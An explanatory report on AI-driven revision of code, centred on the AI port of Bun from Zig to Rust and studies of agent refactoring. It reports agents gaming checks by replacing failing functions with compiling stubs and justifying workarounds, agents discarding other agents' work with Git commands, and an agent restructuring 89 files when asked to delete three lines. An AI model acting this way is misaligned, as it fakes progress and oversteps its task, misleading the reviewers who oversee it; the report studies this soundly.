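# Cheap AI revision of code, proofs and technical documents: new errors, lost history and how to check the result

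## What does it mean to revise technical work, and what has become cheap?

Revising technical work means changing an existing program, proof or document. A revision may be one corrected line or a complete rewrite. Until recently, a large revision took years and a lot of money, and few organisations began one without a pressing reason. AI models can now produce one in days. Checking whether the new version still does what the old one did, or still makes the same claims, has not become cheaper as quickly.

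Most of the vocabulary comes from software, where programmers have long tracked their changes. They store their files in a version-control system such as Git, which keeps each recorded change as a *commit* with its author, time and a short message. A *diff* shows what changed between two versions, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added line. The invented diff below shortens a Python function that averages a sensor's readings and skips missing ones, which appear as `None`.

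```diff
 def mean_reading(readings):
-    total, count = 0, 0
-    for r in readings:
-        if r is not None:
-            total += r
-            count += 1
-    return total / count
+    valid = [r for r in readings if r]
+    return sum(valid) / len(valid)
```

The programmer intended a *refactoring*, which changes how code is organised without changing what it does. The new version is shorter, and many Python programmers would prefer it, but it is wrong. The old condition skipped only missing readings, while the new one, `if r`, also skips zeros, because Python treats zero as false. For the readings 4, missing, 0 and 2, the old function returns 2 and the new one returns 3. If every reading is zero, the old function returns zero and the new one crashes because it divides by zero. Programmers call an error like this, where a revision breaks something that used to work, a *regression*.

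The edit lacks *behaviour preservation*, the property that a revised program gives the same observable results as the original. Testing for this requires an *oracle*, which is whatever decides whether an output is right. The oracle is usually a test suite, a collection of inputs with their expected answers. If the suite for this function contains only the case 4, missing, 2, both versions return 3 and the regression goes undetected. The original program can also serve as the oracle if someone has kept it working.

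A *port* is a rewrite of a program in another programming language that is meant to behave the same as the original. Translating line by line does not guarantee this. For example, whole-number division of −7 by 2 gives −4 in Python and −3 in Rust, because Python rounds down and Rust rounds towards zero. Any two languages differ in many such details, and a test suite may cover few of them.

Prose can suffer regressions too. Suppose a test report contains the sentence "The valve did not fail in any of the 40 tests below 60 °C", and an editor asked to tighten the text changes it to "The valve does not fail below 60 °C." An observation about forty tests has become a general claim about the valve, and readers no longer have the number they need to judge it. A diff will show the change in wording, but no test suite will detect the change in meaning. Someone who knows what the tests were has to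 compare the two sentences carefully, so an edit that took a second may take ten minutes to check.

### What a large rewrite costs now

The clearest public figures on the cost of producing a revision are in a guide to moving programs between languages by Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models. In one month, individual developers there ported ten code packages of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines. They used *agents*, AI models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a file editor or a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run). Anthropic says a million-line migration used to take four years and $3 to $4 million in engineering effort, and it now puts the price at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The port of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, used about $165,000 of AI at list prices and produced a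 million lines in under two weeks, or about 17 cents a line compared with $3 to $4 before. In a smaller project, Mike Krieger, who co-leads the company's Labs group, turned a Python codebase into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend.

These figures call for some caution because Anthropic sells the models and chose the examples. It doesn't name a project behind the $3 to $4 million figure, and the $165,000 covers only computation, not the engineer's salary. But even if the Bun port really cost twice as much, that would be about a tenth of the $3 to $4 million.

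Some of that money already goes on checking. In Anthropic's procedure, two reviewing agents working in separate sessions look for faults in each batch of translated code, and a third settles their disagreements. The company also advises teams to build the oracle before they translate anything, and then to check that it passes the original program and fails a deliberately broken version. Krieger had Claude write a script that ran the old and new programs through seven real-world scenarios and compared the results. Claude then designed a larger set of tests and ran it on four successive nights, fixing what broke. Where an oracle exists, machine checking gets cheaper along with machine writing. Somebody still has to decide whether those seven scenarios are the right ones, which costs about as much as before.

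### How much of the work AI does

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports this alongside a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The two percentages are hard to compare, because Pichai was describing new code at one company, while Sonar's respondents were estimating from memory and included code that AI had only assisted, and neither percentage measures how much work people still had to do.

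Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also found that some components of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gave the figure behind the second finding, reporting that about 88% of code changes at Google still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. Both can be true because an engineer who describes a change, rejects the agent's first attempt and accepts its second has steered the change without writing any of the code.

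OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, measures its own researchers' use of agents by finished tasks instead of lines of code. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers changed what they delegated during that period, so part of the rise may reflect a better choice of tasks. Success also varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex inference coding, which is writing the code that runs finished models.

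Success without human help is a strict standard that much useful work doesn't meet. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to identify successful sessions and excluded those with uncertain outcomes, so the figure leaves out the kind of work that is hard to check.

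Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. The three companies measure different things, so their figures can't be combined into a single share. All three report that people still take part in most of the work, and the agents' part grew quickly within one year at OpenAI and Anthropic.

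### Where the saved time goes

The best evidence from outside the AI companies on what happens when code becomes easier to write comes from economics. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026, to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them late or never. After a firm adopted coding agents, its engineers added 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits, and opened 23% more pull requests (larger bundles of changes submitted for review).

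Chen and Stratton counted the work items that firms closed once the code was in use, and found a rise too small to distinguish from zero. Their estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. To check whether the items had become bigger, they predicted how long an engineer would need for each one, and found no change. They trace the lack of extra output to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed rework. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, on the French trade site Developpez.com, reports that review times rose by 49%.

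The method assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed alike, and the data stop before the models behind Anthropic's ports came out. Still, reviewers responded to the extra code by taking longer rather than approving it without proper review, which caused delays. A firm that cannot accept the delays could instead let its reviewers read less closely.

### What the old cost did as a side effect

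The effort and risk of rewriting used to act as a safeguard, although nobody designed them to. They limited changes to roughly the number that the available people could read, and they forced people to discuss a rewrite before starting it. Anthropic says a team used to face a frozen roadmap, two parallel codebases for quarters or years, and a risk to the careers of those in charge if the new version reached only 90% of the old one's behaviour. A proposal had to be very good to go ahead. Now, the company says, "the worst case scenario is you delete the branch and try again", and one chronic bottleneck is reason enough to start. Krieger ran his entire migration three times and threw away the first two results.

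Revising a program by hand also produced someone who understood the result. An engineer who has spent two years moving a program by hand knows why the odd-looking line in the billing module is there. Under Anthropic's guide, developers review the results of the process and leave individual failures to the agents. When a mistake recurs, they amend the rulebook that the agents follow and regenerate the affected files. Developers come to understand the rulebook this way, which is different from understanding the program. That knowledge is still useful, and it is written down, while the engineer's knowledge often was not.

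There is good reason not to regret the effort that revision used to take, since it prevented useful repairs as well as whims. Krieger's team waited about thirty minutes at every release while the Python tools built their program for each platform; after the port, a compile that had taken eight minutes took about two seconds. The team had put up with the wait because fixing it was more trouble than waiting. Scientific software offers worse examples. OpenAI, writing on agents in scientific computing, points to published studies in which research programs often failed to install on a fresh machine or to run as documented. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* explains that small academic teams wrote many of these tools to support a single paper, and that whole fields now depend on them. It covers a field report on eight cases in which agents updated such software.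 The agents could modernise and speed up the programs, and much of the labour moved from writing code to verifying results.

The effort that revision once required was a crude filter, because it stopped large changes whether they were badly needed or pointless. Its main benefit was keeping the volume of changes in proportion to the capacity for checking them.

### A simple model of surviving errors

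A little arithmetic shows why that proportion matters. Let *N* be the number of edits, *p* the chance that an edit introduces an error, and *m* the share of errors that checking misses. On average,

surviving errors = *N* × *p* × *m*.

Take an error rate of 0.5% per edit. The percentages are illustrative.

| Edits | Errors introduced | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 80% | 0.2 |
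| 20,000 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 30% | 70 |

With 200 edits, roughly one project in five or six ends up with an error. With 20,000 edits and equally good checking, every project ends up with errors, typically 20. To get back to the earlier average of 0.2 errors per project, checking would have to catch 99.8% of the errors, or the writer would have to make one hundredth as many.

The last row shows what happens if the same reviewers have time to read only 7,500 of the 20,000 edits properly and let the other 12,500 through unread. They still catch 80% of the errors in the edits they read, but that is only 30% of all the errors. Each edit beyond what they can read adds 0.005 of an error to the total on average, five times as much as an edit they read.

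Several of the assumptions are weak. The model treats *m* as a fixed property of the checking, but the errors that survive a check tend to be those it cannot detect. If a test suite never uses zero as an input, running it again will not find the fault in the sensor function. For the same reason, two checks that each catch 80% of errors will together catch 96% only if they fail independently, and two reviewers with the same habits do not fail independently.

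Errors also cluster. Agents that share a rulebook will repeat one bad rule in every file where it applies. The average number of errors may be the same as before, but finding one can lead to the repair of hundreds. And *m* need not rise with *N* where a machine does the checking, since a test suite checks many changes as well as it checks a few. The strained case fits work that people must read: design decisions, arguments, most documents, and code without a good oracle.

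The formula counts every error as one, although some errors affect far more work than others. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, 2026. According to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that rested on it. The formula also leaves out the errors that a revision removes. A rewrite that removes a hundred old errors and introduces twenty new ones leaves the program with fewer errors, but users had probably learned to work around many of the old ones, and nobody yet knows where the new ones are.

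## What happened when AI rewrote a million-line program in eleven days?

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI agents to port Bun, the toolkit he created for running JavaScript and TypeScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in eleven days. People download Bun more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, employs Sumner, and supplied the model for the port, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner discloses these ties at the top of *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the fullest account of the port. Anthropic profits if the port looks good, but outsiders can check part of the account because Bun's code is public.

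The million lines are the ones that the port added. The Zig original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments.

### Why Bun left Zig

A JavaScript engine automatically frees memory that a program has stopped using, but in Zig, programmers free memory themselves. Bun combines the two, so wherever Zig code handles a JavaScript value, programmers have to work out what frees the memory and when. If nothing frees it, the program leaks memory until it runs out. If the program frees memory too early, it may go on using memory that now holds something else, an error called a use-after-free. Freeing the same memory twice can crash the program. Sumner lists thirteen bugs that the team fixed in version 1.3.14, the last version written in Zig, and nearly all are of these kinds.

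Rust's compiler rejects most such mistakes before the program runs, and it automatically adds the clean-up code where a value goes out of use. The protection is weaker inside blocks marked `unsafe`. Bun needs many of these blocks because it calls large libraries written in C and C++.

Sumner thought a port by hand would take three engineers about a year, with no bug fixes or new features in the meantime, and says the team would never have done it. The plan had been to enforce stricter coding rules in Zig. He tried the port with AI as a week's experiment and did not expect it to work. On May 5, after developers had noticed the code and begun to argue about it, he commented that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", according to heise's *AI Porting*. He merged it into Bun's main version nine days later.

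### From a porting guide to a merge

Sumner chose a mechanical port, in which the agents would translate file by file and keep Bun's architecture. Reviewers could compare each Rust file with its Zig original, and developers who knew the old code could still find their way around the new code. The team would make the code more natural Rust afterwards.

He began by spending about three hours discussing with Claude how each common Zig pattern should look in Rust. Claude wrote the results down as a porting guide, which Gergely Orosz describes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* as a 600-line file. For example, the guide forbids Rust's standard functions for files and networking, because Bun has its own.

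Rust programmers often have to state how long a piece of memory must last, which is called its *lifetime*. The Zig code did not record lifetimes, and the guide could not supply them. Sumner therefore had agents read every field of every data structure, trace how the program used it, and propose a lifetime. Two more agents checked each proposal for faults. The translating agents consulted a table of the results, and Sumner read through both the table and the guide himself.

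A trial on three files followed. For each file, one agent (the implementer) wrote the Rust version, and two reviewers checked it against the Zig original, the guide and the table. A fourth agent applied their corrections. This method is called *adversarial review*, in which a person or a separate AI session looks for reasons why a change is wrong. Sumner kept the roles apart because he thinks a session that has written code tends to accept it, as a human author does.

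The full run on 1,448 files went wrong after about two minutes. The agents shared one working copy of the code, and some ran Git commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted work, including other agents' work. Sumner banned those commands, along with the compiler and other slow commands, and split the job across four working copies with 16 agents each. Together, the 64 Claude agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. This stage took about two days, according to Orosz, and none of the code worked at the end of it.

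Bun's Zig code had compiled as a single unit. Sumner wanted to split it into about 100 packages, which compile faster, but Rust does not allow circular dependencies between packages. Once agents had resolved these, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. A script saved the errors to a file and grouped them by package, and agents fixed them batch by batch, reviewing and correcting the fixes. According to Orosz, this took about twelve hours, much of it while the team slept. Compiler errors suit this method because each one points to a particular place in the code, and recompiling shows whether the error is gone.

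An error can also disappear without being fixed. When agents were told to get every package to compile, they replaced functions that failed with stubs, placeholders that compile but do not do the work. They also began writing long comments explaining why a workaround was acceptable. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and says both habits stopped within a few hours.

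The first version that compiled crashed on startup. Agents repaired it command by command until it could run Bun's test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so could test the Rust version as it had the Zig one. Some tests start 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk, and the machine crashed several times even after Sumner had put limits on these tests. On the team's build servers, 972 test files failed at first, and 23 failed two days later. On May 14 every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner checked that the tests had really run, tried some commands by hand and merged the code.

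The reviewers had caught serious errors along the way. In one, the new code handed a data channel to a C library to be closed. The library closes channels a moment later and then frees their memory. By then, Rust would already have freed that memory automatically at the end of the block, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again. Rust's automatic clean-up was the main reason for the port, but here it caused the kind of bug the port was supposed to prevent. The compiler reported no problem because it cannot check what a C library does.

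The port took 6,502 commits, not counting merges, and added 1,009,272 lines. The test suite made 1,386,826 checks in 60,624 tests on Debian Linux, and about a million checks on Windows. At list prices, the port cost $165,000. That covered 690 million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and far more input, including 72 billion tokens stored from earlier requests and reused at a lower price.

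Sumner mostly watched the agents' output. As in Anthropic's guide, he had faults fixed by changing the instructions and left the code to the agents. He also read "a lot of the code" alongside the Zig original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. He cannot have read all of it, since a million lines in eleven days is more than 90,000 lines a day.

### Nineteen known regressions

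By July 8, users and developers had found 19 regressions, and the team had fixed them all. Sumner explains four and says most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One concerned an assertion, a line that stops the program if something the programmer believes to be true turns out to be false. Simplified, the two versions were:

```
Zig:   assert(try graph.insertStale(file) == expected);
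Rust:  debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected);
```

Both lines add a file to a list and then check that it landed in the expected position. Bun's development server uses the list to update a web page while its author edits the source. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program has to add the file before it can call `assert`. In Rust, `debug_assert!` is a macro, and the compiler removes the whole line from the version that users receive, so that version no longer adds the file. As a result, live updates failed in some projects that used React, a library for building web pages, although they worked in the developers' debug version.

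Another regression involved text in UTF-16, an encoding that stores characters in two-byte units. A damaged file can have an odd number of bytes. Bun's old Zig routine divided the length by two and rounded down, so it ignored the leftover byte. The Rust routine that replaced it stopped the whole program if the length was odd, so a damaged file that used to produce slightly incomplete text now crashed Bun. One bad upload could have brought down a server that read text this way. The team went back to ignoring the extra byte.

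Three things together caused the bounds-check regression. Bun keeps long file names in a list that grows in blocks. In the Zig version, each block held 2,048 names, a quarter of the list's planned size. The translating agent wrote 64 instead and marked it in a comment as a placeholder to be replaced in a later phase of the port, but no later phase replaced it. That cut the list's capacity from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

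The port copied an old mistake from the Zig code, which went one place past the end of a table when it reached the limit. Few projects can ever have come near the limit when it was 8.4 million. Rust checks every access to a table and stops the program if the access is out of bounds. The team had built the Zig version for macOS and Linux without those checks, so it would have overwritten whatever lay next in memory. A crash still breaks the user's build, but it is easier to find and fix than silent damage to memory.

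The last published example affected coloured text in the terminal. Bun's developers write short markers such as `<r>` in their messages, and a routine turns these into colour codes. In Zig this happened during compilation, before the program inserted any text into the message. The Rust routine processed the finished message, including any markers in the inserted text. When `bun update -i` listed packages, it inserted each name as a clickable link, and the code that ends such a link finishes with a backslash. The routine read this backslash together with the `<r>` after it, removed the backslash and printed the letter r, so a package called oxfmt appeared as "oxfmtr". The team fixed this by replacing the routine with a macro that processes the message before the program inserts text.

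Only three of the four fit Sumner's explanation well. The fourth, the number 64, was unfinished work, similar to the stubs that the reviewers had learned to reject. A comment marked it as unfinished, so a search for such comments before the merge would have found it.

### Why the tests missed them

The suite made over a million checks, but each of these faults appears only under particular conditions. To catch the first, a test would have had to run the finished version of the development server with a React project and invalidate the right file. Another test would have had to read UTF-16 text with an odd byte at the end. A third would have had to load more than 270,000 long file names, which is slow and which nobody had a reason to try. Only a test that compared the exact output of an interactive command would have caught the stray letter.

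Bun's developers had also written the tests with Zig in mind. They had no reason to test whether the code inside an assertion runs in the finished program, because in Zig it always did. Most tests check for mistakes that somebody once made or feared. Different mistakes are likely in a new language, so the old tests work best against errors that were likely in the old one.

Two reviewing agents read every line, but in the assertion example the Rust line looks exactly like a faithful translation. Comparing the two texts won't reveal the problem; a reviewer has to think about what each language does with the line. A second session of the same model is also hardly an independent check.

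Nineteen regressions in a million lines is about one per 53,000 lines, a good result for work of this size. But the count includes only regressions people had noticed by early July, when the Rust version was available in test releases and inside Claude Code, and most Bun users were still on the Zig version.

### What improved

The clearest gain is in memory use. When one process packaged the same 60-file project 2,000 times, version 1.3.14 grew to 6,745 MB, while the Rust version levelled off at 609 MB. The team had tried to fix this leak in Zig but had not merged the fix, because without automatic clean-up nobody was sure it was correct. By July, Sumner counted 128 bugs that users could reproduce in 1.3.14 and that the Rust version had fixed. The Rust version was also 2 to 5% faster in the team's benchmarks.

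Prisma, a database company that runs customers' programs on Bun, checked whether the Rust version fixed two problems it had had with the Zig version. A test script that had used more than 900 MB after about 96 rounds now stayed near 118 MB for 4,096 rounds. A pool of database connections that had locked up when a paused machine resumed now recovered. Prisma then launched a public test of its service on the Rust version. These results are the best evidence from outside Anthropic, and they concern the kind of bug that the port was meant to remove.

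Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 17. Its typical startup time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds, and Sumner says that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed the switch in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* by searching the program on his own computer and finding the names of 563 Rust source files.

After the merge, the team went through eleven rounds of AI security review. It also set up continuous fuzzing for all the parts of Bun that read structured text. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 proposed fixes, each of which a person reviews.

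### What the critics say

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, published the sharpest criticism, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), the day after Sumner's account. He objects to shipping a million lines of "unreviewed slop" on the basis of a test suite. If the suite is good enough to catch everything, he asks, why did the Zig version have so many bugs? Kelley has a stake in the matter, because Bun used to give $60,000 a year to the foundation behind Zig, and relations had soured well before the port.

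His argument is right about the tests, and the 19 regressions support it. It is weaker as an argument against the port, because the tests were one check among several. Many of the old bugs were memory-handling errors that appeared only when events happened in an unusual order, which tests rarely produce. Rust's compiler rejects many of these errors whether or not a test reaches them. The port relied on AI reviewers, and on Sumner's reading of some parts, to catch errors that neither the compiler nor the tests can detect, such as a changed meaning in ordinary code.

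Kelley also doubts that Rust deserves the credit for the improvements. Sumner attributes the speed gain to an optimisation that works across languages when the compiler assembles the finished program, but Kelley replies that Zig had offered it all along. Kelley also says that most of the work that shrank the program files had nothing to do with Rust. Sumner's own figures partly support him. The port alone saved between 3.8 and 6.8 MB, depending on the platform, and separate engineering brought the total reduction to about 20% on Linux and Windows. Sumner says the port saved space largely because the Zig code had overused one feature of the language, which Kelley had been warning the team about for years.

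Sumner writes that the team was already fuzzing Bun around the clock before the port, but Kelley says the whole team had told him in calls that they were not fuzzing anything. If Kelley is right, the team changed languages without first trying fuzzing, a standard way to find memory errors.

The developer Tero Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, suggests that the AI agents' effort might have gone into careful Zig code instead. Nobody has tried this, so every comparison sets the new Rust version against the old Zig version, which didn't get the extra months of AI work. The memory leak is the strongest case for Rust, because the team had tried to fix it in Zig and given up. Piirainen also argues that the many `unsafe` blocks undermine the promise of memory safety. In July they covered about 27,000 of 780,000 lines, and 78% of the blocks were a single line long, typically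 a call to a C library. Anyone looking for a memory error can now start with those lines, whereas in the Zig version the error could have been anywhere.

Other complaints concerned what followed the merge. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) pointed out on July 27 that Bun had gone eleven weeks without a release, though for years it had rarely gone more than a month. In the preceding 18 days, the number of open pull requests from the team's AI account, robobun, had risen from 1,277 to 2,475. He estimated that running the automatic tests on all of them, one after another, would have taken about 86 days. He also thought the $165,000 left out much of the real cost, such as the test servers and the staff who kept working on the port. If the port was still costing $10,000 a day, which is a guess, the total would be near $800,000. Lockwood grants that the Bun team never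 claimed the job was finished for $165,000.

By mid-August, when Piirainen wrote, the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests, and Sumner had announced and missed several release dates. Piirainen quotes him as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now came from "Claude prompting Claude". The backlog shows that agents were proposing changes faster than the project could test and judge them, although open pull requests don't harm users and the team can close any it doesn't want.

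Sumner writes that in May he was confident enough to commit to the rewrite but "not yet confident enough to release it", and he had never presented the merge as a release. The stable version came out 98 days after the merge. That was about nine times as long as the port had taken, but the team was also adding many new features in those months.

### The changed tests

Shortly after the merge, xiphias2, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, claimed that the port passed its tests because somebody had changed them. If true, this would be the most damaging accusation against the port. Sumner, who posts there as Jarred, called it false. The merge changed 28 test files, adding 1,312 lines and removing 141, and most of the added lines were new tests. Nobody deleted a test file, switched off an existing test or removed a check from one.

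The team did change a threshold. One test checks that Bun reports an error instead of crashing when the memory for nested calls is full. It used a file with values nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version uses less memory for each level, so it read the whole file, and the test failed because there was no error. The team raised the depth to 200,000, at which Bun again runs out of that memory. The change was justified because 25,000 levels no longer filled the memory, but someone had to know the test's purpose to see that the fault was in the threshold rather than the program. An agent told to make a test pass could make the same edit for a bad reason, and the diff would look the same.

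According to Sumner's reply, the merge added five tests, switched off from the start, to track known bugs in the port that the old suite did not cover. The team already knew about these bugs when the suite passed on every platform.

### The releases since August

Bun 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, came out on August 20. The release post, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), reports more than 2,900 fixed issues, up to 35% lower memory use, and 1,517 additional passing tests from the suite of Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. Not all of these gains come from the port, because the post covers everything since version 1.3.0, which was still in Zig. The team had also replaced the memory allocator in Bun's JavaScript engine and rewritten the modules that handle web traffic.

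Two weeks later a much larger group of users had found more faults. *Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred Sumner, 2026), the notes for the next release, labels at least fifteen of the 202 fixes as regressions in 1.4.0. Web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early. A command to delete a folder and its contents failed, which affected a widely used database package. On macOS, Bun could not find some addresses that a company's private network supplied.

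The notes do not give the causes, so they don't show how many of the fifteen faults came from the port. At least one probably did not, because it concerned arrays that contain themselves. The JavaScript engine handles those, and it is a C++ library that the port did not change. Even if all fifteen came from the port, the known total would be 34, or about one for every 30,000 lines. The faults were more ordinary than the earlier ones, though. Programs often set a short time limit on a web request, and it is surprising that neither the test suite nor three months of test releases had exposed the problem.

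*Bun v1.4.2* (Dylan, 2026) fixed two more regressions the next day. Both came from 1.4.1, not from the port, and one stopped programs built with a popular web framework from loading. Because ordinary updates to Bun also break things, it is hard to say how many regressions came from the change of language.

In October the team released another port, this time of Microsoft's tool for finding type errors in TypeScript programs (Sumner 2026, *Bun v1.4.3*). The port passes all 51,210 official checks, but Sumner writes that such tests "aren't enough" for a program this complex. The team therefore deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and ran the port and Microsoft's original on each one. Every error had to match in file, line, column and error code.

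## How often does AI refactoring change what code does?

Bun's 19 known regressions came from a single port, with an experienced engineer watching and a large test suite to check the result. Most AI revision is smaller and more routine, such as an agent renaming a function, splitting a long one into several, or tidying the code around a bug it is fixing. Researchers have studied tens of thousands of such changes since 2025. They can rarely measure directly whether behaviour has changed, because nobody can run a program on every possible input, so they use proxies, such as whether the functions that other code relies on still exist in the same form, whether the tests still pass, or how much code the agent rewrites.

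### How much refactoring agents do

*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the code before and after 14,998 commits by coding agents in open-source Java projects and found 51,412 refactorings, such as renaming a variable or moving a method to another class. Refactoring was the explicit aim of 26.1% of the commits, which contained 32,611 of the refactorings. The other 37% of refactorings were in commits with a different purpose, such as fixing a bug. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study but puts this share at over 53%, a figure that may come from an earlier version. On either figure, a reviewer who checks for changed behaviour only in commits labelled as refactoring will miss a large share of the refactorings.

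About 72% of the refactorings in the labelled commits changed the signature of a class, method or field (its name, its inputs or which other code may use it). The most common reasons given were easier maintenance and better readability. Horikawa and colleagues found small improvements in the size and complexity of classes, but no consistent drop in the number of known design flaws. None of their four research questions was about whether the programs still behaved the same.

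### Breaking changes by agents and by people

Signatures matter because other code depends on them. If a programmer renames an input of a Python function, changing `fetch(url, timeout)` to `fetch(url, timeout_seconds)`, any program that calls the function with `timeout=10` will stop with an error. Software can find many such *breaking changes* by comparing two versions of the source code without running either.

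Ferdous and colleagues built a detector of this kind and ran it on pull requests from popular Python projects, 4,798 by agents and 1,026 by people. It found a potential breaking change in 3.45% of the agents' patches and 7.40% of the human ones, where a patch is the changes that one commit makes to one file. For some kinds of task, the agents had the higher rate.

| Task | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
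| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Routine upkeep ("chores") | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Agents broke interfaces less often than people when adding features or fixing bugs. When refactoring, they broke them about one and a half times as often as people, even though refactoring should not affect users of the code.

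However, the human pull requests were much larger, averaging 36 patches to the agents' five, and a large change is more likely to redesign an interface on purpose. The detector doesn't distinguish deliberate breaks from accidental ones. Deleting an outdated function counts as a break even if the project's owners asked for it, which may explain part of the agents' 9.35% for chores.

Two of the researchers each checked 94 of the flagged changes and confirmed about 95% of them, so the detector raises few false alarms. Nobody measured how many breaks it misses. It cannot detect a change inside a function whose name and inputs stay the same, so it would have missed the faulty edit to the sensor function, which dropped zeros from an average.

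### Code that depends on the change

Newer models still break *callers*, the places elsewhere in a program that use a function. In *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) chose 150 files from 15 Java projects and had five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, refactor them. Each model refactored each file twice, once from a single prompt and once through a workflow with separate planning and checking steps. The instructions listed the functions that other files used and told the model to preserve them.

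Of the 1,455 complete results, 106 (7.3%) lacked a function that another file still appeared to call. About a third of the chosen files had no detected callers and so could not fail this check. Excluding them would raise the rate to roughly one in ten. The rate was 6.5% with the longer workflow and 8.1% with the single prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A second check, for changes to conditions, error handling and other sensitive code, raised a warning for 19.9% of the results. A warning doesn't prove that behaviour changed, because rewriting a condition can leave its meaning intact. Tests gave a clear outcome for only 65 results, of which 60 passed and five showed a regression. The researchers also classed 93.8% of all results as high risk, including 50 of the 60 that passed. Five changes to a file's imports and other dependencies were enough for this label, so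 it is of little use for predicting failures.

Each model could edit only one file, so it could not update callers in other files after changing a function. A Java compiler would report most of these errors before the program runs, although the researchers did not compile the results. In Python, the same mistake can go unnoticed until the program reaches the call.

Agents that can edit a whole project often stop too early. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 170 tasks built from large refactorings that developers made in 70 projects and seven programming languages. The developers changed an average of 11.5 source files per task, and one task, from NASA's flight software framework F Prime, involves 244 files including tests. The best agent, which used GPT-5.2, passed every test on 41.2% of the tasks.

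To see where attempts went wrong, Shi and colleagues counted the files that two of the models edited. On small changes, the models edited about as many files as the developers did. On larger changes, they edited fewer. 90% of the developers' solutions stayed within about 20 files, while 90% of the agents' attempts stayed within about ten. The agents often changed the central files correctly but missed calls in outlying files, configuration or test data.

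The best agent failed 58.8% of tasks, but not every failure was a regression, since an agent that changes nothing also fails. A half-finished rename usually causes an obvious error, but it can be harder to notice when an agent renames a setting in the code and not in the configuration file. The program may then ignore the user's value and use its default without warning.

### Restructuring that nobody asked for

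Some agents instead do far too much. One agent, asked to remove three lines of unused code, restructured 89 files in a change of 16,881 lines. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and examines how typical it is. The paper compares 3,691 attempts by agents to resolve 128 reported issues in Java projects with the developers' own solutions. Refactoring was not requested in any of the issues.

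Refactoring appeared in 21.43% of the agents' patches and 36.72% of the developers', with averages of 0.66 and 1.75 refactorings per patch. When making other changes, people evidently refactor more than these agents did, and the change of 16,881 lines was exceptional. All twelve models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer agents may behave differently.

Tian and colleagues found that patches with unrequested refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling, after controlling for task difficulty, model, patch size and other factors. They found no significant link between unrequested refactoring and whether the patch resolved the issue. Both findings can be true if most of the patches that failed to compile would have failed the tests anyway.

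Changes to whole methods had the worst results. In one example, an issue in Jackson, a Java library for reading and writing data, called for a second version of an existing method with one more input. Simplified, the difference was this:

```
Needed:  keep    deserialize(parser, context)
         add     deserialize(parser, context, oldValue)

Agent:   replace deserialize(parser, context)
         with    deserialize(parser, context, oldValue)
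```

Another part of the library requires the version with two inputs, so the agent's code no longer compiled. The agent had responded to a request for an addition by restructuring existing code.

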